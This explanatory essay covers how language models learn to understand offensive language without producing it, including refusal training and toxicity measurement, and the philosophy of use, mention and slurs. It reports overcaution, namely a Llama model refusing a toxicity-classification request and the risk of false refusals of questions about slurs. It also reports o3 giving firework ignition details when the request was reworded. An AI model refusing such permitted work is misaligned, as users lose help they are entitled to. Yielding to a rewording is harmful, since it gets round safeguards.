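# Teaching Language Models to Understand Offensive Language Without Producing It

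## Offensive words and how a language model learns them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people sometimes ask them about offensive language. Suppose a user receives the message "Typical [slur], late again" from a colleague. The user has never seen the word and asks the assistant what it means and how serious it is. The assistant's developers want the model to know the word well enough to answer, but they usually do not want it to call anyone by that word.

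A good answer gives more than a dictionary definition. It tells the user which group the word targets and that it demeans people for belonging to that group, which makes the message much worse than a complaint about lateness. How much worse depends on the context. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults and ran 24 focus groups for *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), a study by the British communications regulator, Ofcom. Participants judged offensive language by what was said, how it was broadcast, who said it and why. They thought some terms for race, nationality and ethnicity were harmful at any hour. *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026), from New Zealand's broadcasting regulator, the BSA, likewise found that racial slurs and terms for specific communities were the least acceptable language.

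The assistant has only the colleague's words, so it cannot tell whether the colleague belongs to the targeted group, or whether sender and recipient are old friends with a rough sense of humour. A good answer therefore explains what effect the word normally has and which circumstances would change that.

### Slurs, profanity, insults and polite hatred

A slur demeans people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexual orientation, as in "[slur]s ruin every neighbourhood." Profanity is taboo or vulgar language that need not target anyone, as in "the damn printer has jammed again." An insult belittles a particular person or audience and can use only ordinary words, as in "You have the brains of a doorstop." Hateful text doesn't need taboo words either. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a study of hate speech detection, gave its survey participants the example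 "All [religious group]s are terrorists. Deport them all!"

These kinds of offensive language overlap, so a classifier has to judge them separately. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) includes a classification prompt that does this. The prompt limits the label "obscene" to profanity and vulgar or sexually explicit wording, uses "insult" for name-calling and ridicule, and allows "toxicity" for hostile rhetoric even without swearing. A sentence can receive all three labels, though none of them applies to mere disagreement.

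Participants in Ofcom's research found swearing more acceptable than discriminatory language because they did not see swearing as aimed at particular groups. Much swearing is not aimed at anyone. According to *Taboo language across the globe*, taboo words make up about 0.5% of the words adults speak, or about 80 a day, and one of their functions is group bonding. *Reasons for Swearing as a Form of Self-Talk in Sport and Exercise* distinguishes social swearing, which builds bonds and adds humour, from annoyance swearing, such as when someone stubs a toe. Discourse, which makes forum software, warns that a standard toxicity detector would flag even friendly profanity such as "I f*****g love you man."

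Hate speech can be polite. "I have nothing against them personally, but you can't trust people of that faith with money" contains no word that a filter could catch. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, lists stereotypes, sarcasm, irony, humour and metaphor among the ways people express hate implicitly. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) counts about a third of the offensive or toxic sentences in two standard datasets as implicit. In another dataset, built to study implicit hate, the share is 87%.

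*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) treats implicit abuse and harmless swearing as related problems, because a detector that has learned to associate abuse with certain words misjudges both. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of error in AutoMod, the automatic chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments they sent. When they added slurs to comments it had missed, it removed every one. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or to encourage.

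*HateCheck* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for hate speech detectors, has separate categories for these distinctions, including hate with slurs and hate with profanity. The harmless categories include profanity without hate, innocent words spelled like slurs, slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for friendly use, and denunciations that quote the hate they oppose. A detector that flags text only because it contains an offensive word will fail most of these harmless categories.

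### From raw text to an assistant

Software first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A common word is often a single token, while a rare slur may be several, each of which also occurs in innocent words. For every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make that token more likely. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

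L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the loss, while one with a probability of 50% adds about 0.7.

Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever it is given in the way such text tends to continue. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often five early models produced toxic text. They took the openings of real sentences from the web and had each model continue every opening 25 times. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the openings that a toxicity detector had rated harmless.

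A language model learns to write a word and learns what it means at the same time. Take the training sentence "He called the goalkeeper a [slur], and the referee sent him off." At the position of the slur, the loss trains the model to make that word more probable, and predicting it well also requires some grasp of who says such things and when. At the later positions, the loss trains the model to predict the referee's reaction, which is easier if the model represents the word as a serious offence rather than a nickname. The loss adds up the errors at all these positions, and the corrections change the same set of weights. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, write that the ordinary objective "inherently entangles" generation and understanding, and they propose a loss that treats risky tokens differently.

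Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) goes through a typical sequence of stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model practises next-token prediction again, this time on examples of good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the Olmo 3 assistant was trained on about 2.2 million examples in fine-tuning, 260,000 pairs in preference tuning, and roughly 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning.

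Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes its traditional form, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright. The OpenAI researchers found this method brittle. Their model o3 gave detailed figures for igniting a firework compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give them when the wording sounded slightly more sinister. The model had learned to react to the apparent intent of the request. A question about a slur risks the opposite error, a false refusal, because the request itself contains the alarming word.

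For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a reward based on the answer. One grader scores the answer's safety s between 0 and 1, another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale, and the reward is the product, r = h × s. For the colleague's message, a clear explanation of the slur should score high on both. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets a low reward, and an answer that joins in the abuse gets none. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from plain refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

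Developers also apply different rules to different kinds of offensive language. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) made avoiding swearing a guideline that context can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists hateful content directed at protected groups under the document's platform rules.

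### Toxicity scores and linear probes

Researchers have to measure both comprehension and production to find out whether training has separated them. They have mostly measured production with toxicity scores, which are an automatic classifier's estimates, usually between 0 and 1, of how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. The best-known source is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable commenting that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Gehman and colleagues treated the toxicity score as a probability and counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher.

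The probability that a Perspective score represents depends on how common toxic texts are in the collection. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Real collections contain far fewer toxic texts. In one set of Wikipedia comments, about 11% are labelled toxic. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a text is toxic in the balanced collection, then by Bayes' rule the same score means an only slightly better than even chance among those comments.

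The service also scores each text without information about the speaker, the audience or the conversation, so a slur gets the same score whether a bigot or a friend uses it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how well AI systems recognise reclaimed slurs, places Perspective near the bottom of the systems it tested. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and Hartmann and colleagues report that a later version labelled 49% fewer of the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings toxic. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements after that.

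One common tool for measuring comprehension is the linear probe. As a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe takes one such list, h, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and classifies the text by the total, w·h + b. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last-layer activations for 8,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher total than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.

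A high probe score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it when answering a user. The test also only separates toxic from non-toxic language, so a probe could pass it even if the model has not learned which group a given slur targets.

### What counts as understanding, and what counts as producing

Saying that a model "understands the slur" in the colleague's message could mean several things. A probe of the model's activations might distinguish the message from an ordinary complaint about lateness. The model might label the message correctly as hate speech, define the slur well, including its force and its target, or translate the message faithfully into French. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) reports that a small Llama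 model, when asked whether a text was toxic and why, replied, "I cannot generate text that is toxic." The reply doesn't classify the text, although a probe might have found the right verdict in the same model's activations.

"Produce" also has several meanings. In the weakest sense, a model produces a slur whenever the word appears in its output, even in a definition. A definition only mentions the slur, meaning that it talks about the word itself or about what someone said. In a stronger sense, the model uses the slur to talk about the people it names. In the sense that matters most to the person targeted, the output derogates someone, as the polite sentence about people of a certain faith does without any slur. A ban on specific words therefore blocks definitions but misses derogatory sentences that contain no slur. When Gehman and colleagues blocked a list of profanities and slurs in GPT-2,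 the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, after a harmless opening, fell only from 48% to 43%.

Some tests of understanding even require production, in the weakest sense of outputting an offensive word. A faithful French translation of the message needs a French word that expresses equal contempt, and a translator who softens it misreports what the colleague wrote.

IBM ran into an early form of the problem with Watson, the question-answering computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reports that the researcher Eric Brown wanted Watson to cope with slang, so he fed it the Urban Dictionary, a popular website of slang definitions. Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and in a test it answered a researcher's query with the word "bullshit". Brown's team of 35 built a filter to stop the swearing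 and deleted the Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory. The deletion also removed the definitions of harmless expressions such as "OMG" and "hot mess", which Brown had wanted Watson to learn.

Developers can't remove a dictionary from a modern language model's weights as cleanly as they could from Watson. Instead, they filter the training text, change the loss or teach the model to refuse. Any of these might make a model less likely to abuse people but also worse at recognising abuse. Or the model might still recognise abuse but learn the wrong boundary, treating a user who asks about a slur like one who wants to use it against someone.

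## Using a word, mentioning it and quoting it

The colleague who wrote "Typical [slur], late again" used the slur, while the user who asks what it means only mentions it. Similarly, "Jim went to Paris" uses a name to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name. Both "Jim" examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), according to which it is surprisingly hard to describe the distinction more exactly in a way all philosophers would accept.

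### Wilson's definition and a test for it

Researchers who want software to find mentions need an exact definition of a mention. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from Wilson's *Distinguishing Use and Mention in Natural Language* (2010). A token t, or a set of tokens, in a sentence is a mention "if t refers to a property of the token t". A token here is one occurrence of a word, not one of the fragments into which a language model's software splits text. In "'Bananas' has 7 letters," the property is the word's length. In "Dan said 'bananas'," it is the fact that Dan said the word.

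Taken literally, the definition is too narrow, because having seven letters is a property of the word "bananas" in general, not only of one occurrence. *A Computational Theory of the Use-Mention Distinction in Natural Language* (Wilson, 2011) gives a broader definition, in which a speaker mentions a word by producing it to draw attention to some property of that occurrence or of its type, the word in general. The property may be the word's spelling, pronunciation, meaning, connotation or original source. When a user asks how offensive a slur is, they mention the slur, because they are drawing attention to its connotation.

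Wilson briefly tried to train people to label texts with this definition, without success, and wrote a substitution test for them instead. The labeller replaces the word with "that word" or "that name", assuming readers know which one is meant, and checks whether the sentence still means the same. "Spain is the name of a European country" passes, so it mentions "Spain", but "Spain is a European country" fails because no name is a country. "[Slur] is an insult" can become "That word is an insult", but the same substitution in "The [slur] is late again" changes the meaning from a person being late to a word being late. The test gives the wrong result for a few unusual sentences, such as "Cat is the first word in this sentence," which becomes false after the substitution. It also works only for someone who already understands the sentence well enough to notice a change of meaning.

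### Tarski and Quine: a quotation is a name

In writing, the standard way to mention a word is to put it in quotation marks. Philosophers disagree about how the marks work, and therefore about what happens to the quoted word's meaning.

The logician Alfred Tarski wrote in 1933 that a word together with its quotation marks can be treated as a single name, like a person's name. W. V. Quine wrote in 1940 that the parts of a quotation "count for no more than serifs or syllables". In "'Cicero' has six letters," the orator's name adds no more meaning to the quotation than "let" adds to the word "letters". This explains why the sentence becomes false if "Cicero" is replaced with "Tully", another name for the same man. On this theory, a slur in quotation marks would have none of its usual meaning. Scholars dispute whether Tarski and Quine believed the theory, but both described it clearly.

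Davidson (1979), in *Quotation*, objected to the view that quotations are names, because people have to learn names but understand new quotations at once. A reader who has never seen a certain Chinese character still knows what a quotation of it refers to. If quotations were names without structure, the link between a word and its quotation would be an accident of spelling, like the letter "a" at both ends of "Atlanta" and "Alabama". Mario Gómez-Torrente replied in 2013 that some names follow a rule. Someone who has never heard of East 6th Street can still work out that it runs between East 5th and East 7th.

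That reply doesn't help with another of Davidson's examples: Quine says that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature". The words in quotation marks are Quine's, so Davidson mentions them, but he also uses them, because without them the clause after "that" has no verb. If they were only a name, the sentence would be as ungrammatical as "Quine says that quotation Ted."

### Davidson: quotation marks point

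Davidson proposed that the quotation marks do the referring and are short for "the expression a token of which is here". The words between them are displayed, like a fish that an angler holds up while saying "I caught this fish today." The fish helps the listener to understand, but it is not part of the sentence. In the same way, the meaning of a quoted slur would contribute nothing to an ordinary quotation. But a speaker can also point at words while using them with their normal meaning, which is how Davidson explained the Quine sentence.

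Corey Washington objected in 1992 that people usually leave out quotation marks when they speak. If the marks do the referring, as Davidson held, then nothing in a spoken "My name is Donald" refers to the name. García-Carpintero (1994), in *Ostensive Signs*, offered two replies on Davidson's behalf. The context may stand in for the missing marks, or the speaker may literally say something false, that he is his own name, and listeners work out what he meant. García-Carpintero admitted that Washington's own theory handles these cases more naturally, but still preferred Davidson's on balance.

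He also corrected one part of it, Davidson's claim that quotation marks pick out a shape. A reader told in writing to pronounce the word "expresso" has to produce a sound. In the corrected theory, a quotation can pick out anything that people naturally connect with the displayed word.

### Washington and Saka: a word can refer to itself

Washington's theory, which he traced to Gottlob Frege, is that a quoted word refers to itself. The quotation marks only show readers that the word has this role, so a speaker can leave them out when the role is obvious. A quoted slur would therefore refer to a word and not to a group of people.

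García-Carpintero objected that the same quoted word can refer to different things. "'Gone' is cursive" is about a style of lettering, and "'Gone' sounds nice" is about a sound. Washington had allowed for some of this variety by holding that quotations can refer to types, tokens or shapes, but something then has to determine which of them a given quotation refers to.

For Paul Saka, the speaker's intention determines whether a word is used or mentioned. He starts from the claim that any utterance of "cat" makes several things available at once, including the spelling, the sound, the concept of a cat and the word's extension, which is the set of things it applies to, in this case cats. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) sets out the resulting definitions. Speakers use a word when they produce it intending to refer to its extension,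 and mention it when they intend to refer to something else associated with it. A speaker can have both intentions at once, which accounts for Davidson's example. Quotation marks help readers recognise the intention, but a mention doesn't need them.

The 2024 article argues that a quoted word keeps its meaning, so anyone who knows a slur will still think of its target and the contempt it expresses when they read it in quotation marks, even though the writer is not applying it to anybody. This helps explain why quoted slurs can offend.

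Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore object that Saka's theory permits too much. Suppose that everyone in a conversation associates the word "money" with love. Saka's theory would then allow "'Money' plays a central role in many people's lives" to mean that love does, which it can't mean. Saka's account partly meets this objection because it requires speakers to make their intention recognisable to the audience, which rules out private associations. It doesn't rule out an association that the whole audience shares, so the objection keeps some force. Wilson nevertheless chose Saka's theory for his study of real texts because it allows for mentions without quotation marks and for words that are used and mentioned at the same time.

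### Who answers for which words

Suppose Leila says, "My manager is a stickler." Someone who reports this can do it in three ways.

| Kind of quotation | Report | Whose words they are |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Leila said, "My manager is a stickler." | Leila's inside the marks. The reporter answers for copying them correctly. |
| Indirect | Leila said that her manager was a stickler. | The reporter's. Leila answers only for the content. |
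| Mixed | Leila said that her manager was "a stickler". | Leila's inside the marks, the reporter's outside them. |

The indirect report would still be correct if Leila had said "My boss is obsessed with rules," so readers can't tell who chose the word "stickler". That is harmless here, but if the word were a slur, they would not know whether Leila, the reporter or both had used it for the manager. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* holds the reporter responsible for clearing this up. It also gives the example of a witness who repeats a defendant's racist sentence in a court deposition. The witness has to quote it exactly, and any moral blame for the words belongs to the defendant.

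Mixed quotation is more complicated than the table suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts as correct the report that Kant said concepts without intuition "are empty", although he wrote "sind leer", so the quoted words can be a translator's. Reporters also remove hesitations from quotations. Quoted words can keep the original speaker's point of view. When a newspaper reported that Alan Greenspan's agreement with another official had proved "quite a surprise to both of us", "us" meant the two officials, not the journalists.

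### Hard cases

Writers sometimes mention a word without putting quotation marks around it. Simon Fraser University's *use and mention* shows that philosophers do this too, citing John Stuart Mill's statement that snow and other objects "receive the name white". The omission is common online. Gligorić and colleagues cite a comment of the form "I deleted the [group] are dumb comment", whose writer is reporting an insult, not making one. On Saka's account, this is simply a mention. Washington thought that only speakers could drop the marks, so for him it is a mention with faulty punctuation. A follower of Davidson could say that the context supplies the marks, or that the sentence is literally a use that readers charitably take as a mention.

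With scare quotes the problem is reversed, because the word has quotation marks but is still being used. Someone who writes that the "experts" were wrong again is referring to certain people while suggesting that the word doesn't suit them. For a couple of years Davidson tried to keep single quotation marks for mentions and double ones for scare quotes, but he gave up when he realised that a writer can use and mention the same words at once. Gómez-Torrente holds that scare quotes only signal distance and do not seem to affect whether the sentence is true, which makes them closer to ordinary use. On either view, a writer who puts a slur in scare quotes and applies it to a person has used it.

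Spelling a word out can be a use or a mention. A parent who says "We have no more C-A-K-E" is using the word to talk about cake, while a caller who says "My name is spelled S-M-I-T-H" is mentioning a name. Tarski and Quine also considered a theory on which every quotation describes an expression by listing its letters in order. *The Wonder of Signs* points out that someone who describes a name this way never articulates it. A speaker can therefore identify a slur without saying it. Under Wilson's definition, the speaker mentions the letters but not the slur, because the slur doesn't occur in the sentence. Under Saka's, whether the speaker mentions the slur depends on whether saying the letters counts as producing the word.

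Hiding part of a word with an asterisk doesn't change whether the writer is using or mentioning it. "The d*mn printer has jammed" uses the word, and "D*mn is a mild word" mentions it. Theories differ on what the second sentence mentions. On Davidson's original view, a quotation picks out a shape, which here would be the one with the asterisk rather than the word the writer has in mind. García-Carpintero's correction allows the quotation to pick out the full word, and so does Saka's account, provided readers recognise the word.

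Suppose the user's friend reads the colleague's message aloud. If the friend begins with "He wrote," this is direct quotation. If not, the quotation isn't part of a larger sentence, and François Recanati calls this open quotation. He used such cases against Davidson, whose theory would add a pointing phrase that has no grammatical role. On Saka's account, the friend mentions the slur if the aim is to convey what the colleague wrote. A friend who looks at someone in the room while reading the slur, and means that person, uses it as well as mentioning it.

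An actor who plays a bigot may shout a slur at another character. The character uses the word, but the actor doesn't intend to refer to any real person with it and so doesn't meet Saka's condition for use. The actor isn't drawing attention to the word itself either. The actor therefore neither uses nor mentions the word under both Saka's and Wilson's definitions. A philosopher who extended Recanati's open quotation to the stage could still call it a mention.

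A dictionary entry is easier to classify. The headword is a mention on all these theories, although Davidson's has to explain how bold type can function as quotation marks. The words of the definition are used, and an example sentence is a mention of a whole sentence in which someone might use the word. Writing such an entry also takes a different skill from ordinary speech. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, distinguishes learning how people use words from being able to explain those patterns when asked.

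### How to recognise a mention

The surrounding words are usually the best evidence of whether a word is being used or mentioned. Nouns such as "word", "name" and "term" signal a mention, and so do verbs such as "say", "call", "mean" and "spell". For example, one opinion in *CuRIAM* (2023), a collection of U.S. Supreme Court opinions in which annotators marked language about language, discusses how an act "defines" the term "pollutant".

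No single word is a reliable sign, though. Wilson describes a 2004 study of everyday English conversation by Anderson and colleagues, who found some form of language about language in about 11% of sentences. They identified ten words that occurred mostly in such sentences, among them "said" and "pardon". Even for the best of the ten, only 84% of uses were in such sentences, and for seven the figure was below 70%.

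Punctuation is an unreliable sign of mention because writers leave out quotation marks where a mention needs them, and also use them for emphasis, for titles or to distance themselves from a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example from a packet in a new pair of shoes: Do not "eat"! Wilson used quotation marks, bold type and italics only to collect candidate mentions. He found 1,339 sentences with at least one of them in 1,000 Wikipedia articles, and then had to judge by hand which highlighted words were mentions.

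Sometimes a sentence alone doesn't show whether a word is being used or mentioned. Wilson's example is "Elmo has four letters," said about the puppet from *Sesame Street*. It could mean that the name has four letters or that the puppet is holding four letter-shaped toys. Quotation marks would make the first reading more likely, but a listener can't hear them and has to know what is happening on the screen.

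## Why slurs offend, even inside quotation marks

A slur can offend people even when it is only mentioned. Suppose the assistant answers the user's question with "'[Slur]' is a derogatory word for people of that religion." The answer doesn't apply the word to anyone, but a reader who belongs to the religion may still flinch. Philosophers disagree about why, because they disagree about what gives slurs their power.

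Any explanation has to cover both derogation and offence, which are easy to confuse. Derogation is the act of demeaning a person or group, while offence is the hurt or indignation that hearers feel. Either can occur without the other. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, imagines a case of derogation without offence. Two homophobic friends are alone with a man they believe to be gay, and one of them calls him by a slur. The man barely understands English, doesn't know the word and will never meet anyone else who does. The speaker has demeaned him even though nobody takes offence or ever could.

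*The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) avoids printing real slurs by taking its examples from the Harry Potter novels, where bigots use "mudblood" instead of the neutral "muggle-born" for wizards whose parents are not wizards. Jeshion prefers to test sentences with real slurs, because people more easily misjudge how a sentence sounds when the slur is invented.

### If the insult is in the meaning

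Most theorists hold that slurs offend because of what they mean or convey. Christopher Hom and Robert May argue that the insult is part of what determines whether a sentence is true. On their account, "Hermione is a mudblood" means roughly that Hermione deserves a low moral opinion because she is muggle-born. The sentence is false because nobody deserves that for their birth.

Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, counts this as an advantage. If "mudblood" and "muggle-born" had the same meaning, "All muggle-borns are mudbloods" would be as certain as a truth of logic, and anyone who denied the bigot's claim would be wrong.

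Jeshion accepts that "mudblood" and "muggle-born" pick out the same people, so for her "Hermione is a mudblood" is true if Hermione is muggle-born. But the speaker also expresses contempt for muggle-borns and presents being muggle-born as what Hermione fundamentally is. The slur works like the neutral word spoken in a contemptuous tone. Contempt here means looking down on people, which need not involve any particular feeling. People can look down on a group while admiring its food, or without realising it.

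Elisabeth Camp argued in 2013 that a slur signals a perspective, a whole way of thinking and feeling about a group. Harmless words can differ in this way too. Lepore and Stone, in *Pejorative Tone*, give the example of "blossom" and "bloom", which can refer to the same flowers. According to the Oxford English Dictionary, "blossom" suggests the promise of fruit, and "bloom" suggests the plant at its most beautiful. Camp objected to the view that slurs express contempt, because some people who use them feel disgust or fear, or are merely dismissive. Jeshion replied that disgust and dismissiveness are among the ways people show contempt.

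All these accounts have to explain why slurs offend even in sentences that don't apply them to anyone. "Hermione is not a mudblood" still insults muggle-borns. Anderson and Lepore (2011), in *Slurring Words*, use negation to argue against accounts like Hom's, because if the offence lay in what the sentence says about Hermione, denying the sentence should remove it. Reported speech raises a similar problem. Someone who says "Eric said that a [slur for women] ran for President in 2008" insults women even if Eric's own words were "a woman".

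Other theorists treat the insult as a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted. "John stopped smoking" presupposes that he used to smoke. A speaker can report that sentence without accepting the presupposition, as in "Mary said that John stopped smoking, but he never smoked." But a slur can still offend when reported this way, as in "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood, but there is nothing wrong with muggle-borns."

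Hom answers that denying a sentence doesn't undo the thought in it. To understand "Hermione is not a mudblood", hearers have to sort wizards into mudbloods and others, and people who aren't bigots find it disturbing to see the world that way. The speaker also implies that this is an acceptable way to sort people. Jeshion's account explains denial more easily, because it holds that the contempt is not part of what the sentence claims. Similarly, "The damn printer isn't broken" still expresses annoyance with the printer.

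Stojnić and Lepore also object that nobody can say what the demeaning meaning is. If every slur for a group means that its members are contemptible, two slurs for the same group should be equally bad, but often one is much worse. If each slur has a more specific meaning of its own, speakers should contradict themselves when they deny that meaning, as in "It lasted two weeks, but not a fortnight." But "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" is offensive, they argue, without being contradictory.

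Hom replies that people can use a word correctly without knowing everything about its meaning, just as they used "water" without knowing water's chemistry. A bigot can therefore deny part of what a slur means without misusing the word. This accounts for the missing contradiction but doesn't explain why two slurs for one group differ in strength. Hom thinks a theory of meaning can leave that detail to the study of particular ideologies.

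Jeshion disputes the example. She thinks someone who uses a slur as a weapon and then professes love for the group sounds incoherent, as if grabbing at an excuse. Both sides rely on their own sense of what sounds odd, so the example does little to settle the dispute.

### If the meaning is innocent

Anderson and Lepore concluded that no account based on meaning can succeed. In their view, a slur offends because it is a prohibited word, and anyone who says it risks offending the people who care about the prohibition. The prohibition covers every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence. Lepore and Stone compare it to parents' rules about swearing. A child who repeats Aunt Mary's swear word just to report what she said will hear that it is a bad word and that children shouldn't say it either.

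On this view, the wishes of the people the word names are enough to justify the ban. What others call a group is part of the group's culture, so the group may decide which names are acceptable. Lepore and Stone add that one of them used to think no insult was worse than being called "Matt" instead of "Matthew".

Critics reply that people usually ban a word because something is already wrong with it. Camp pointed out that a ban alone doesn't distinguish slurs from profanity, which many institutions also prohibit, or explain why slurs affect their victims and witnesses so strongly. Some banned words for groups wouldn't be slurs. The Académie française discourages English loanwords in elevated French, but a loanword for a group of people wouldn't demean them just because the academy disliked its origin. Slurs can also exist without a ban, since a minority in a deeply racist society may lack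 the power to prohibit a slur it suffers under.

Slurs also create and strengthen hostility when nobody present objects to them. A racist leader who uses a slur in a speech to fellow racists breaks no rule they care about, but the word still encourages their hatred. The philosopher Lynne Tirrell argued in 2012 that a Hutu radio station helped incite the genocide of the Tutsis by constantly calling them cockroaches. Fasoli and colleagues (2015), whose experiment Stojnić and Lepore cite, reported in their title that exposure to homophobic epithets leads to "dehumanizing and physical distancing from gay men".

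A prohibitionist could answer that people who knowingly break a group's rule about its own name treat the group as unimportant, and encourage others to do the same. This argument is strongest when the group itself made the rule, so it is weaker for slurs against infants or people with severe mental disabilities, whose relatives and friends are often the ones who object.

Lepore and Stone keep the prohibition but explain it by what they call tone. They take the idea from the logician Gottlob Frege, who noted that "dog" and "cur" have the same meaning but bring different things to mind. They use the term for everything a word evokes beyond its meaning, such as images, emotions and historical associations. They compare slurs to the swastika, which German law restricts separately from anti-democratic propaganda in general. They argue that the general law would be enough if the symbol worked like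 a word with a meaning. The comparison is suggestive, but lawmakers may also single out a symbol because a specific rule is easier to enforce.

The tone account explains why a community might want a ban, but it predicts little about any particular slur. Lepore and Stone think the effects are too varied for a general theory, and they mostly decline to describe the tone of slurs that target other people. Anderson and Lepore had also argued that tone can't fully explain why slurs offend, because someone who has learned a slur only as the name for a group might have no negative opinion of its members.

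*A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* (Antony, 2025) attributes the offence to the word's history. A typical slur is a name that a group did not choose and was given under oppression or discrimination. People who supported that oppression used the word, and some still do. Targets take offence because they recognise that the word has such a history. How much it hurts depends largely on whether the oppression continues and how many people want that oppression to return.

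Antony argues against building contempt into a slur's meaning, since people can learn the word without knowing that it is a slur. When she worked at a racially mixed day camp in Massachusetts, some white eight-year-olds who were angry with her called her the n-word, although she is white. She thinks they had mistaken it for an insult that fits anybody. Hom could accept this case, because he thinks a slur's meaning depends on society and not on what each speaker knows. The case is harder for an account on which competent speakers express contempt for a particular group, unless that account says that the children hadn't fully learned the word. Jeshion's account leaves room for this reply, because she limits it to speakers who fully understand the slur.

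### The argument from quotation

Quoted slurs are supposed to decide between these two families of accounts. Anderson and Lepore made the argument famous, and it has the following steps:

1. Quotation removes a word's meaning from what a sentence says.
2. Slurs still offend inside quotation marks.
3. If slurs offended because of their meaning, they would stop offending when that meaning was no longer part of what the sentence says.
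4. Therefore, slurs do not offend because of their meaning.

The third step often goes unstated, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Lepore and Stone support the first step with sentences about spelling. "'Semantics' is nine letters long" is true whatever semantics is, and the same could be said truly of a nine-letter nonsense word. Stojnić and Lepore extend the point to words that do more than describe. Someone who explains what "ouch" means doesn't express pain, and someone who explains the French "vous" isn't being polite to anyone.

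These examples show that the quoted word's meaning doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, but they leave open whether it affects readers. On Saka's theory of quotation, readers still have access to that meaning, which is why *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* rejects the first step. The sentence "The meaning of 'cat' is a small domesticated carnivore" even directs attention to the quoted word's meaning. The first step therefore holds for what a sentence states, but not for what it brings to mind.

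Editors act as if slurs offend even when quoted. According to Lepore and Stone, the *New York Times* and every major American broadcast network forbid slurs even in quotations, and Stojnić and Lepore note that academic papers about slurs often begin with an apology for printing them. These rules and apologies show only that writers and editors expect offence. They don't measure how much a quoted slur hurts, or whether it hurts less than one aimed at somebody.

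Philosophers' own reactions to slurs are a poor substitute for measuring how much the words offend. Anderson and Lepore warn that in the quiet of a study, one can easily convince oneself that a particular slur is harmless. They advise readers to imagine how a member of the targeted group would react to overhearing it.

Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi investigated empirically how offensive reported slurs are in *How bad is it to report a slur?* (2019), and both sides of the debate cite their work. Stojnić and Lepore cite it as evidence that slurs still offend when quoted. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* lists it among works sceptical about how far slurs keep their force in quotations. Both descriptions could be right if reporting a slur reduces the offence without removing it.

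Prohibitionism in its simplest form would have trouble explaining any reduction in offense when a slur is quoted. If the ban covers every occurrence, quoting a slur should break the rule as much as using it does. Prohibitionists would have to say that the ban on mentions is weaker, or that people forgive violations more readily when they see a reason for them. Accounts based on meaning have a simpler explanation, because a quoted slur doesn't apply its insulting meaning to anybody.

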